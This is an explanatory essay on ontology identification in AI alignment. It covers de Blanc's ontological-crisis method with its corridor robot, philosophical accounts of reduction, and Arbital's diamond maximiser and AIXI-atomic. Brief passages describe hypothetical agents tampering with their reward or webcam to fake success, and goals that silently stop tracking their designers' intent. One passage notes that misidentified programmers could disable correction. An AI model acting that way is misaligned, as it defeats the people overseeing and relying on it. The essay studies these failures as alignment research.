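# Can human value concepts be recovered inside a more accurate machine world model?

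## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial systems pursue what people intend. A capable system uses a world model, an internal model of its surroundings, to predict its observations and the effects of its actions. The model's ontology is the set of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. People state their wishes in their own ontology, which includes persons, pains, promises and coins. Ontology identification means finding what, if anything, in the system's world model corresponds to the things people care about. It is an open question how far this can succeed when the system's model is more accurate than any human one and has a different ontology.

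Wei Dai gives an example in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. A robot collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains everyday objects, which obey something like high-school physics, and a little psychology for the people and pets. Its goal is a utility function, which gives each possible state of the modelled world a number, higher for better states. Then a prankster swaps in a world model based on modern particle physics. The house contains as many coins as before, but the control program crashes because the utility function requires a list of objects with shapes and colours, and the new model doesn't supply one.

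*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this predicament an ontological crisis. An agent whose goal refers to an ontology it has given up cannot rank outcomes, and so cannot plan, until something connects the goal to its new model. Alignment researchers use the term "rebinding" for redefining the goal in the new model's terms so that it still concerns the intended things. For instance, a machine built to maximise diamond would have to rebind "carbon atom" when it discovered the atomic nucleus. De Blanc's approach is to translate between the ontologies with a map φ, which takes each new state to an old state or to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)), or at the expected value of U when φ(s) is a distribution.

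Defining the goal over the system's own sensory inputs avoids the crisis altogether, because their format stays the same however often the world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, takes this approach and maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a machine's builders care about what it does to its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for that. It may also be easier for the agent to manipulate the signal than to improve the world.

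Dai's essay argues that people are in the same position as the robot. Human world models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic, and they attach an amount of pain to a person much as a database attaches a field to a record. Particle physics has no such variable for pain. People have mostly coped by keeping their everyday ontology and using physics to help with particular predictions, so nobody has yet had to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain.

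### Reduction by derivation

Physics has changed its ontology several times, and philosophers of science have written extensively about what happens to the old concepts when it does. Their central term is reduction. The standard account comes from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* sets out its two conditions. The first, derivability, requires that the laws of the old theory follow logically from the laws of the new one, together with auxiliary assumptions. The second, connectability, concerns vocabulary. If the old theory has a word that the new one lacks, no law containing that word can be deduced from the new theory alone, so Nagel called for bridge laws to link the two vocabularies.

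"Genes are stretches of DNA" and "light waves are electromagnetic waves" are both bridge laws. Neither follows from what the words mean. Biologists needed difficult experiments to establish the link between genes and DNA, and Nagel held that in any worthwhile reduction the bridge laws are hypotheses that evidence could overturn. Because deduction preserves truth, anyone who accepts the new theory, the bridge laws and the assumptions must also accept the old laws, and is justified in continuing to use them.

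According to Butterfield's *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), Nagel also required that whatever a bridge law picks out in the new theory play some role there, which people tend to forget. He added this because a bridge law could meet the logical requirements and still be a million pages long, giving nobody any understanding of the old theory. A long list of unrelated conditions joined by "or" does not qualify. The requirement seems at least as important for values as for physics, though Butterfield does not extend it that far. A definition of "suffering" in a machine's variables that no person could read or check would be a poor basis for trusting the machine with the concept.

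Even the textbook examples fail Nagel's test when it is applied strictly. Under Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground has constant acceleration, but under Newton's theory its acceleration increases slightly as it gets closer to the Earth's centre, by about three parts in 100,000 over a drop of 100 metres. The difference is too small to matter for most purposes, but the two laws still contradict each other, and a statement cannot be validly deduced from a consistent theory that it contradicts.

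Kenneth Schaffner amended the model in 1967 to meet this difficulty. What one derives from the new theory, in Schaffner's version, is a corrected form of the old theory. The correction must predict more accurately than the original, must show where the original went wrong and why it worked as well as it did, and must stay closely analogous to it. Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, lays out a later refinement, the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner model, as a procedure:

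1. Derive, inside the new theory and under restricted conditions, a set of laws that mimics the old theory.
2. Use bridge laws to rewrite those laws in the old theory's vocabulary.
3. Check that the result is strongly analogous to the old theory.

In a real case from optics, Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations to derive modified versions of Fresnel's laws for how much polarised light a surface reflects and transmits. The modified laws predict nearly the same amounts as Fresnel's.

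Critics object to the last step because everything resembles everything else in some respect, so "strongly analogous" may exclude very little. In physics this problem is often harmless, since one can compare two numbers and state the error. It is more serious if one applies the model to values, an extension that comes from neither Schaffner nor Rosaler. If a better theory produced a corrected version of "consent" or "cruelty", someone would have to judge whether it was close enough to the original, and the theory's predictive accuracy would not settle that.

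### Reduction by taking a limit

Physicists and philosophers use the word "reduction" differently, as Thomas Nickles pointed out in 1973. Philosophers say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity, while physicists say that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. The direction is only a convention, but there is also a difference of substance, which Rosaler isolates by making the two directions agree. Philosophers following Nagel derive one set of laws from another using bridge laws. Physicists recover the old theory by applying a mathematical operation to the new one, usually letting some parameter tend to a special value.

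Nickles thought derivation and taking a limit suited different jobs. Derivation is for explaining, and it relates theories that describe the same phenomena at different levels, such as the theory of heat and the mechanics of molecules. Taking a limit relates a theory to its successor, and it justifies continued use of the older theory by showing why it succeeded. In the simplest case, a quantity Q of the old theory is a limiting case of a quantity Qₓ of the new theory if Qₓ tends to Q as the parameter x tends to its special value. Nickles also required the limit to make physical sense. A body's speed can be small compared with the speed of light, for example, but the speed of light is constant, so a limit in which it grows without bound describes no actual body.

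The procedures can work together. Nickles suggested that a limit may supply the close analogy that Schaffner's account leaves vague. But limits cannot always replace bridge laws. Classical mechanics represents a particle's position by three numbers, while quantum mechanics uses an operator, which one can think of as an infinite array of numbers. Rosaler observes that no limit turns an infinite array into three numbers. One must first decide which quantum quantity represents the classical position (the average value of the operator is the natural choice), and that decision is effectively a bridge law.

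Whether a limit recovers the old theory also depends on how the new theory behaves as it approaches the limit. Course notes from the University of Connecticut's *Perturbation methods* (2025) give the usual definitions for a problem with a small parameter ε. The problem is regular if its exact solution smoothly approaches the ε = 0 solution as ε shrinks, and singular if the ε = 0 solution differs in character from the solutions at neighbouring values of ε.

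School algebra is enough to show the difference. The equation x² + εx − 1 = 0 is regular. At ε = 0 its roots are 1 and −1, and at ε = 0.1 they have moved only to about 0.951 and −1.051. The University of Oxford's *Perturbation Methods Lecture Notes* contrast it with an equation in which ε multiplies the squared term:

εx² + x − 1 = 0

The quadratic formula gives x = (−1 ± √(1 + 4ε)) / 2ε, and for small ε the two roots expand as

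x = 1 − ε + 2ε² − …

x = −1/ε − 1 + ε − …

| ε | One root | The other root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | −10.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | −101.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −1001.0 |
| 0 | 1 | none |

As ε shrinks to 0, one root tends to 1 and the other to minus infinity. At ε = 0 the squared term vanishes, leaving x − 1 = 0, which has only one root. A small ε makes the squared term negligible near x = 1, but near x = −1/ε the squared term is about 1/ε, as large as the term in x, however small ε becomes.

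A change of variable recovers the missing root. Writing x = X/ε turns the equation into X² + X − ε = 0, which is regular because it still has two roots at ε = 0, X = −1 and X = 0. The root that went to infinity in x now tends to −1. The root that tended to 1 in x now tends to 0, and we can't tell from that limit alone where it was in x. So whether a limit is singular can depend on the variables we choose, and each choice preserves some features and loses others.

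The same pattern may hold for values, though this is an inference and does not appear in the algebra lecture notes. In the analogy, the equation at ε = 0 represents the human description of the world, and the full equation represents the machine's. The root near 1 has a human counterpart that is slightly wrong and easy to correct. The other root has no human counterpart, and a goal stated in human terms assigns it no value.

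In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Robert Batterman writes that regular limits between physical theories, like the one from relativity to Newtonian mechanics, are the exception. He argues that reduction fails where the limit is singular.

### Supervenience, multiple realisability and emergence

Philosophers also use relations weaker than reduction, such as supervenience. Mental properties supervene on physical ones if no two situations can differ mentally without also differing physically. The lower-level facts then determine the higher-level ones, but supervenience provides no method for working out the higher-level facts from the lower-level ones. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, describes it as reduction that allows infinitely long definitions. A theorem by the logician Evert Beth shows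 that supervenience implies ordinary definability in some cases, but it requires assumptions about the theories' language that Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson found implausible. If pain does supervene on physics, a complete physical model would determine every fact about who is in pain, but there might still be no way for anyone to write down how.

Multiple realisability is the fact that different lower-level properties can constitute the same higher-level property. The standard example is pain, which presumably involves one kind of physical state in a human brain and another in an octopus's. Jerry Fodor and others took this to rule out bridge laws, because there is no single physical property that "pain" could be identical with. Butterfield thinks Elliott Sober decisively refuted this argument in 1999, but the dispute continues.

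Emergence is the most contested term of the three. Butterfield defines it as behaviour of a whole that is novel, in that it shows features the parts lack, and robust, in that it stays the same under varied assumptions about the parts. Others add that one cannot derive emergent behaviour from a theory of the parts, which makes emergence and reduction incompatible by definition. Batterman has tied emergence to singular limits, while Butterfield argues that taking a limit can be a way to derive the novel behaviour. Much of the disagreement is over definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reduction is compatible with weak emergence, on which the parts still determine everything about the whole, but not with strong emergence, on which they do not.

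### Three questions to put to every case

There is a general reason to expect that a translation exists. John Wentworth's post *Egan's Theorem* starts from the maxim that "it all adds up to normality", meaning that a new model has to reproduce the old one wherever the old one worked, or it is wrong there. Wentworth asked whether anybody knew of a stronger theorem, under which the new model would have to contain the old one's structure as well as match its predictions. One commenter answered that nothing guarantees a simple mapping between theories. Another participant knew of neither a proof nor a counterexample for that claim.

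Matching predictions is certainly not enough to recover a concept. The oxygen theory of combustion explains the burning that phlogiston theory explained, but it has no phlogiston in it. A machine with the goal of conserving phlogiston would have nothing in the oxygen theory to rebind its goal to.

Even if a translation exists, it may not be unique. A commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* suspected that the problem has far too many solutions. If we require only that the change-collecting robot still collect change in the setting it was built for, a great many goals defined over particles will qualify. These goals match for coins on a carpet but may differ in almost every other situation. Choosing among them requires a further standard, and if the concept is moral, the choice of standard may itself be a moral choice.

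The domain over which the translation holds also matters. Galileo's law is accurate near the ground, and the root near 1 is a good guide while ε is small. Rosaler argues that reductions in physics hold between models of particular systems, one system at a time, and that it is a mistake to look for a wholesale reduction of one theory to another. Rosaler doesn't extend this argument to values, but if something similar is true of them, a translation that works for human beings as they now live could fail in other conditions. Dai suggests that the everyday ontology might fail for people with a vast number of running copies, or for group minds with no clear boundary between individuals. A powerful AI system pursuing a goal stated in human terms could bring about such conditions itself, and the goal would then no longer have a settled meaning.

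## A robot whose corridor is longer than it thought

De Blanc's proposal to value a new state s at U(φ(s)) requires a map φ, and most of the 2011 paper is about how to find one. The paper covers a class of ontologies small enough to write out in full, and its main example is a robot in a corridor that it thought had four squares but actually has five.

De Blanc imagined a programmer who writes one ontology by hand and assigns utilities to its states. The agent has a probability distribution over many other ontologies, and an automatic method transfers the utilities to all of them before the agent starts running. De Blanc simplifies this to two ontologies: O₀, in which the programmer stated the goal, and O₁, which the agent now believes is more accurate.

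### Finite state models

Each ontology is a finite state model whose hidden states the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a state that depends on that action and the previous state, and outputs an observation that depends only on the current state. Both the new state and the observation may be partly random. De Blanc assumes that the possible actions and observations belong to the agent's body, so they stay the same when the ontology changes.

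A few tables of probabilities specify such a model completely. Every action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with a column for each current state and a row for each next state. A single output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

In the old corridor the robot can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The matrix for moving right and the output matrix are:

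```
        0 0 0 0
T₀ᴿ  =  1 0 0 0          1 0 0 0
        0 1 0 0    A₀ =  0 1 1 0
        0 0 1 1          0 0 0 1
```

The third column of T₀ᴿ has its 1 in the fourth row because a robot on square 3 that moves right arrives on square 4. The second and third columns of A₀ are identical, so the two inner squares look the same to the robot. The goal is to stand at the right-hand end, so square 4 has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The new model follows the same rules but has five squares, three of which look alike.

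### Choosing the map

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so a programmer's label for a state, such as "right end", makes no difference. If the models were identical apart from their labels, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they were nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. φ is stochastic, meaning that it maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc simultaneously looks for a second map, from old states to new ones, and writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

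The criterion comes from bisimulation, a computer-science concept in which each of two systems can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The new model should also simulate the old one in the same way. The two models should predict similar observations too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

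De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) )

This is the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when P is the truth, and it is zero only if the two are the same. Nothing in the corridor is random, so each column of its matrices makes one outcome certain. The divergence for a column then reduces to log(1/q), where q is the probability that the approximation gives to the outcome that really follows. With logarithms to base 2, a q of one half costs one bit, and a q of zero costs infinitely many. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total:

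Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

(The paper's displayed formula has a slip in the two observation terms. They appear here as its prose describes them.)

In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper uses this measure, since it isn't symmetric and the paper doesn't argue for it. In the corridor example, the choice of measure does seem to affect the answer.

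### Four squares become five

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score until none does. The search found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves but that may not be the best overall. The best result of ten runs gave this φ, where each column shows how one new square divides among the old ones:

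| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle square splits almost evenly because its two neighbours imply different matches for it. Counting from the left wall, it should be old square 3, but counting from the right wall, it should be old square 2. An exact match would have to be a homomorphism, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines for decision models as a map of states and actions that preserves all rewards and transition probabilities. No such map from the five squares to the four exists if "left" and "right" keep their meanings.

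The Kullback-Leibler divergence helps to explain why the search settled on a split. If φ sent the middle square entirely to old square 2, a move to the left would lead to old square 1, which translates back to the left end of the new corridor. The robot actually arrives on new square 2, so the prediction would give the true outcome zero probability and the divergence would be infinite. Sending the middle square entirely to old square 3 causes the same problem for a move to the right. With a measure that limits the penalty for one bad prediction, the search might have settled on either mapping.

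The translation is still rough in the middle. The map back, φ⁻¹, sends the old ends to the new ends. It sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715 and to the middle square with probability 0.270, and it treats old square 3 in nearly the mirror-image way. If the robot moves right from the middle square, multiplying the probabilities through gives about 0.36 for new square 4, where it really ends up, and about 0.50 for the right-hand wall. Old squares translated across and back return as themselves with probability 0.85 or more, which fits de Blanc's remark that the round trip nearly recovers a state, but the new middle square returns as itself with probability only 0.276.

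The goal still carries over to the new model. Composing the old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) with φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the robot should go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. This works because the robot's sensors pick out the right end in both models, which lets φ match the two right ends with certainty, and because the squares that φ blurs together all had a utility of 0, so their average is also 0.

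De Blanc mentions one rival answer, that the robot might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected, but says this "stretches plausibility". It would be the sensible answer if the programmer had given square 4 its utility because of a charging socket there, three steps from the left wall. The old utilities would still be (0, 0, 0, 1), and the robot would still go to the far wall, one square past the socket. In a corridor of four squares, "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left" are the same place, so the utility function cannot record which was meant. This example is not de Blanc's, but it follows from the method, whose only inputs are the two models and the old utilities.

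### A goal that grows along a line

The corridor goal is unusually easy to translate because it is all or nothing. If utility instead rises by one with each square of the old corridor, from 1 to 4, composing it with the same φ gives roughly 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. This keeps the order but makes the steps on either side of the middle square half as large as those at the ends. The uneven spacing affects the robot's choices when it faces risk. An even chance of new square 1 or new square 3 has an expected utility of 1.75, so the robot prefers to stay on new square 2, which has a utility of 2. It would be indifferent if utility rose evenly along the new corridor.

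Colthurst (2013), a commentary on the paper, gives a starker version. An agent believes that its world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility U equals its position. It then discovers that the positions run from 0 to 99. The natural φ drops the last digit, so 47 becomes 4. Composing U with φ makes positions 40 to 49 all worth 4, and the value jumps to 5 at position 50. An agent that wanted to reach the far end will stop at 90, because the last nine steps add no utility.

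Colthurst says that the composition "type-checks", a programming term meaning that every function receives the kind of input it accepts. Here φ returns an old state, which is what U takes as input, so the formula is well formed. This doesn't show that the resulting utility is the one the agent's designers would have wanted. Colthurst thinks they would have wanted something like x/10, which rises smoothly.

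A reply to Colthurst points out that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the probabilities can shift gradually from one old position to the next and the utility need not jump. The middle square of the corridor, with its value of 2.5, is an example. Whether the same smoothing would happen on the longer line depends on how far one move goes. If one move covers ten of the new positions, dropping the last digit already lets the new model simulate the old one perfectly, and there seems to be no reason under the criterion to smooth the probabilities. If one move covers a single new position, the two models have steps of different sizes, a problem de Blanc leaves for others to solve.

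Colthurst's own remedy is to put a prior, an initial probability distribution, over all possible utility functions on the new states. The agent then adopts the most probable function whose average over each group of ten positions equals the old utility. That condition excludes very little. It allows the staircase, x/10 minus 0.45 (the constant affects no choice), and a function that puts a whole group's value on one arbitrary position, so the choice among them depends on the prior. Colthurst calls the prior's content "meta-preferences" and suggests that smooth, symmetrical and simple utility functions should count as more probable.

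These suggestions stop helping fairly quickly. Colthurst imagines a robot that is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another that nobody anticipated. Colthurst holds that there is no predetermined right answer to whether the robot should be risk-averse about the new resource too, and that designers who ignore the question may be surprised by what it does. This seems correct, and in this case choosing a translation amounts to deciding what to want.

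### What the method leaves out

De Blanc's criterion doesn't use the utility function. It selects the map that best preserves predictions, so a distinction that matters greatly to the goal gets no more protection than one that doesn't matter. Later work on similar maps takes rewards into account. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state of one model and a state of another. It combines the difference in their immediate rewards with the difference in where each action leads, discounted for delay. They prove that the best achievable values of the two states differ by no more than this distance, and they use it to bound how much reward an agent can lose by following an old policy in a new model. De Blanc's total error has no such guarantee. But their distance requires known rewards in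 both models, and an agent in an ontological crisis lacks rewards for the new model.

One can also try to state the goal so that it never needs translating. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* assigns rewards to states defined by what the agent would see under every possible course of action. Any ontology that makes predictions then automatically determines a reward for each of its states. Unlike with a reward channel, the agent need not perceive the reward as it occurs and can estimate it by experiment. However, two states that no experiment could distinguish must have the same reward. And if a state behaves in every experiment exactly like a coin toss between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. According to the essay, there is no apparent reason why de Blanc's translation should satisfy this second constraint.

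Colthurst questions whether we need to search for φ, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist adopt a new ontology usually suggests how the old one maps onto it. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for converting and combining velocities. This is plausible for a theory that people built by correcting an earlier one, but less clear for a model that a machine learned from data, since the machine may not have used the human ontology at any stage.

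De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says the paper is meant to open the subject. The method covers only finite state models and cannot handle new sensors, new motors or continuous quantities. It is also computationally intractable for large models. The two corridor maps have 40 entries in total, but a model with thirty independent yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and a single map between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. De Blanc names efficient mapping between larger, structured ontologies as an open problem. Later work on natural latents approached it by studying which variables are sure to translate. A participant in the online discussion thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions remained open.

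The corridor and line examples both involve a change of granularity, in which the new model describes the same environment in finer detail. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) treats such changes as one of several classes of ontological crisis. In another class, the goal refers to something that does not exist, as when someone asks a machine to locate a sister who does not exist. De Blanc's method cannot signal this, because each column of φ must sum to 1, so every new state receives some mixture of old states and hence a utility, however poor the match. A large remaining error would be a warning sign, but de Blanc's paper does not specify how large it must be before the agent should stop trusting the translation.

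## A diamond maximiser that discovers the atomic nucleus

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), by a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given a computer larger than physics allows. The agent's goal is simple, like that of De Blanc's robot, but it acts in the real universe instead of a tiny invented world. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound (joined by shared electrons) to four other carbon atoms. Physics seems to settle what counts as diamond, which it doesn't do for happiness or fairness. Since the goal is clear and computing power is plentiful, much of the remaining difficulty should lie in connecting the goal to the agent's world model.

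*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky started for AI safety research, divides that difficulty in two. "Unknown substrate" means that people may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. "Unknown representation" means that people may be unable to find diamond in the agent's model, which looks to a programmer like a mass of ones and zeros, even if they know exactly what diamond is.

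The companion tutorial, *Ontology identification*, illustrates the second difficulty. A programmer shows the agent graphite and a diamond through its webcam and notes which parts of the agent's model become active. The agent then reorganises its model to save computation, and the programmer has to start again. Both texts predict that this kind of reorganisation will happen long before any AI system discovers new physics, but they concentrate on unknown substrate because it is easier to state formally.

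### Why AIXI has no place to look for diamond

AIXI, the theoretical agent from the first section that maximises a reward signal, has the computing power the problem calls for. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs (strictly, Turing machines, which are idealised computers). Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a prediction of what will arrive from the sensors and the reward channel. At every time step AIXI does the following:

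1. It receives an observation and a reward.
2. It shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them correctly.
3. It uses the reweighted programs to predict the reward from each possible course of action, and takes the first action of the best one.

Simpler programs start with more weight. In the standard version, a program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the starting weight.

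Turning AIXI into a diamond maximiser would mean replacing the predicted reward with a predicted amount of diamond. The programmer knows what a program's outputs mean, because they have the same format as the webcam's data. But AIXI selects programs only for being short and producing correct output, so nothing determines what their internal states mean. A program that predicts well presumably represents the surroundings somehow, but there is no general rule for interpreting that representation.

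As an extreme case, the tutorial suggests that one successful program might simulate a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and has some reason to predict AIXI's next observation. To get a diamond count from this program, one would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and hope it had already worked out how much diamond was in AIXI's surroundings.

A programmer could instead make AIXI maximise pictures of diamonds, since pictures are observations. AIXI would then do best by building a device that took over its webcam and showed it pictures of diamonds.

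### An agent that knows only classical atoms

The obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses in which diamond is easy to find. Suppose the programmers live around 1900 and know about atoms but not nuclei. They restrict the agent to simulated universes of classical atoms, all in the same format. Each atom is a record that lists its element's number and the atoms it is bound to. Carbon's number is 6, so the utility function counts the atoms numbered 6 that are bound to exactly four others numbered 6. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

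Classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong (it implies that a hot body radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths), so in the thought experiment the programmers add ad hoc rules that reproduce everything observed so far. They also tell the agent how to convert simulated light into webcam data, so it doesn't have to work out where in the universe it is. The agent can now calculate how much diamond there is in any future it considers.

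Experiments then reveal the nucleus. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it. AIXI-atomic cannot do this because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its probabilities must still add up to one, so they move to whichever classical universe best predicts the new data. That is probably a universe in which an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

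A rough calculation, which is not Arbital's, shows why such a strange hypothesis would become more probable than the old physics. Suppose the old physics needs one more bit of description, for an ad hoc rule, with every surprising experimental result. Describing the giant computer and the quantum laws it runs takes a fixed number of bits, c, and the results then need no further description. If each bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, the two hypotheses are equally probable after c results, and each further result doubles the odds in favour of the computer hypothesis.

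The utility function still returns a number, but it counts atoms in the universe that contains the computer. On this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are only patterns in the computer's memory. The agent therefore chooses actions for their effect on diamond outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what those actions would be.

Adding quark-based universes to the hypotheses is not enough to fix this. The expected utility of an action a is a sum over hypotheses h:

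EU(a) = Σₕ P(h) U(h, a)

A hypothesis doesn't affect which action an agent chooses if its probability is zero or if every action has the same utility under it. Suppose a second agent believes in quarks, but its utility function always returns 0 for a quark universe because that universe contains no type-6 records. This agent will behave exactly like AIXI-atomic. Even if it is almost certain that its world is made of quarks, it will choose its actions based entirely on the remote chance that it isn't.

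In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong drew up a typology of ontological crises, which Pärnpuu reproduces. He rated an agent that can no longer understand the world as no danger, and one that gains a new goal it cannot influence as a low danger. He thought the worst case was a new utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would have trouble noticing the change.

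AIXI-atomic is in none of these states. A commenter on the typology pointed out that an agent whose hypotheses and goal share a single ontology, unlike de Blanc's agent, never abandons that ontology. It becomes increasingly confused, or it models new observations in the old terms. AIXI-atomic never has to translate its goal into a new ontology, so no step in its operation would reveal that the goal had stopped referring to what its designers meant.

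### Rebinding, and the carbon-14 question

To behave as people want, the agent needs hypotheses that contain nuclei, and a rule that rebinds "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons" when it adopts them. According to Arbital, nobody had even a candidate formula for such a rule. That seems slightly too strong, since de Blanc had already published one, though it is practical only for small models.

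A rule would also have to settle what counts as carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bonds. When atoms were the model's basic objects, the definition of diamond didn't have to mention neutrons. In the nuclear model, defining carbon by its six protons includes carbon-14, while also requiring six neutrons excludes it. Chemists use the broader definition because they classify atoms largely by how they bond. But an agent's goal need not follow chemistry, and the original utility function doesn't specify whether it should.

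Whether the agent counts every carbon isotope or only carbon-12 would affect what it does. Carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom adds to the total only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. The probability of that is about 0.989⁵, or 0.95, so roughly one atom in twenty in an ordinary diamond would stop counting, and the agent would have a reason to separate the isotopes before building anything. Carbon-14 is a further problem because half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent that counts it needs to know how much to value temporary diamond, and the definition of diamond doesn't include time.

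Few people would mind how a machine answered these questions about diamond, but Arbital compares them to whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the answer matters a great deal. It also suggests separating the formal problem from the evaluative one, by first asking how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and then how it should recognise doubtful cases and refer them to people.

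### The proposed remedies

Arbital and the tutorial describe several lines of research, none of them worked out in full. One is to restrict the agent to hypotheses that people can read, such as causal models. AIXI's programs can contain anything, but a causal model at least represents what causes what, so a goal could refer to "the cause of this picture". A simple example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how a set of variables influence one another over time. The hope is that the best hypothesis in a sufficiently rich causal language would already include diamond as a category, say number 803,844 in a list that people know how to search. The restriction need not limit what the agent can predict, because causal models can reproduce any computable sequence of observations. But for the same reason, the best causal model might be a network that simulates some other program that simulates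 the world, and diamond would then be as hard to find as in AIXI.

If people can read the hypotheses, they could search them for something with the structure of diamond. Arbital describes a carbon atom as a thing made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, and diamond is a lattice in which each carbon atom shares electrons with four others. The agent would repeat the search every time its model changed, so nobody would need to know in advance where the model represented diamond. This works only if people can guess how the model will represent protons and bonds, and a new theory might not represent them as separate objects. The description also excludes carbon-14, because it requires six neutrons, even if nobody considered whether carbon-14 should count. Nor does the number of bonds distinguish diamond from lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon with a different crystal structure in which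 each atom is also bonded to four others.

Another approach would define diamond as whatever causes a set of pictures labelled "diamond". However, a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light that reached the camera, the stone, the geological pressure that formed the stone, and the laws of physics. The tutorial suggests that several well-chosen sets of labelled data might together single out the stone, but does not specify which sets. They would have to exclude every other white, sparkly material, including any the agent might invent to score highly.

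Causal definitions also face a problem that Arbital calls "Christiano's hack". A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of AI systems that receive the same data as the agent. If the agent cannot tell itself apart from the simulated copies, the most probable cause of its data becomes whatever the superintelligence chooses.

When several things in the model fit the description, Arbital recommends asking the programmers rather than averaging over the possible matches, as de Blanc's method would, especially if the matches call for different plans. But the agent must be able to find the programmers in its model. If its goal describes them as made of classical atoms, the discovery of the nucleus raises the same problem for "programmer" as for "diamond". The tutorial warns that misidentifying the programmers could disable the procedure meant to correct mistakes. Defining them as the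 source of certain sensory inputs doesn't clearly help, because it brings back the problems of goals defined over observations.

The remaining proposal assumes that any agent with limited computing power would have to model the world at several levels. It would think in terms of wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering, and it would know roughly how these levels fit together. Programmers could define the goal at a high level, such as "that sparkly hard stuff", and let the agent discover what the stuff is made of. Discovering the nucleus would then change the lower levels of the model but not the level at which the goal is defined.

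This resembles how people have kept their everyday ontology while physics changed, and it seems the most promising of the five. But when Arbital published the article, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with maps of this kind, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The high-level description would also need to exclude similar materials such as moissanite, a form of silicon carbide that is hard and sparkly too.

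### Does the problem come from writing goals by hand?

A commenter on the Arbital article argued that the whole problem may be an artefact of the example. Diamond looks so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's world model, but nobody expects to specify human values that way. In more realistic proposals, the system learns what people mean from its perceptions. If it learned what a programmer is under one theory of physics, it could relearn the concept in the same way under the next. The commenter thought it probably wouldn't have to, because its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics.

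Six months later the commenter still considered this a serious concern and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. In conversation, MIRI researchers had offered a subtler justification for the problem, but the commenter knew of no public text that developed it. A similar doubt appears in the comment on Armstrong's typology that distinguished such agents from de Blanc's. According to that comment, designers are unlikely to specify an agent's prior and goal in the same ontology, and a system that extends its values well to new situations before an ontological crisis will very probably continue to do so afterwards.

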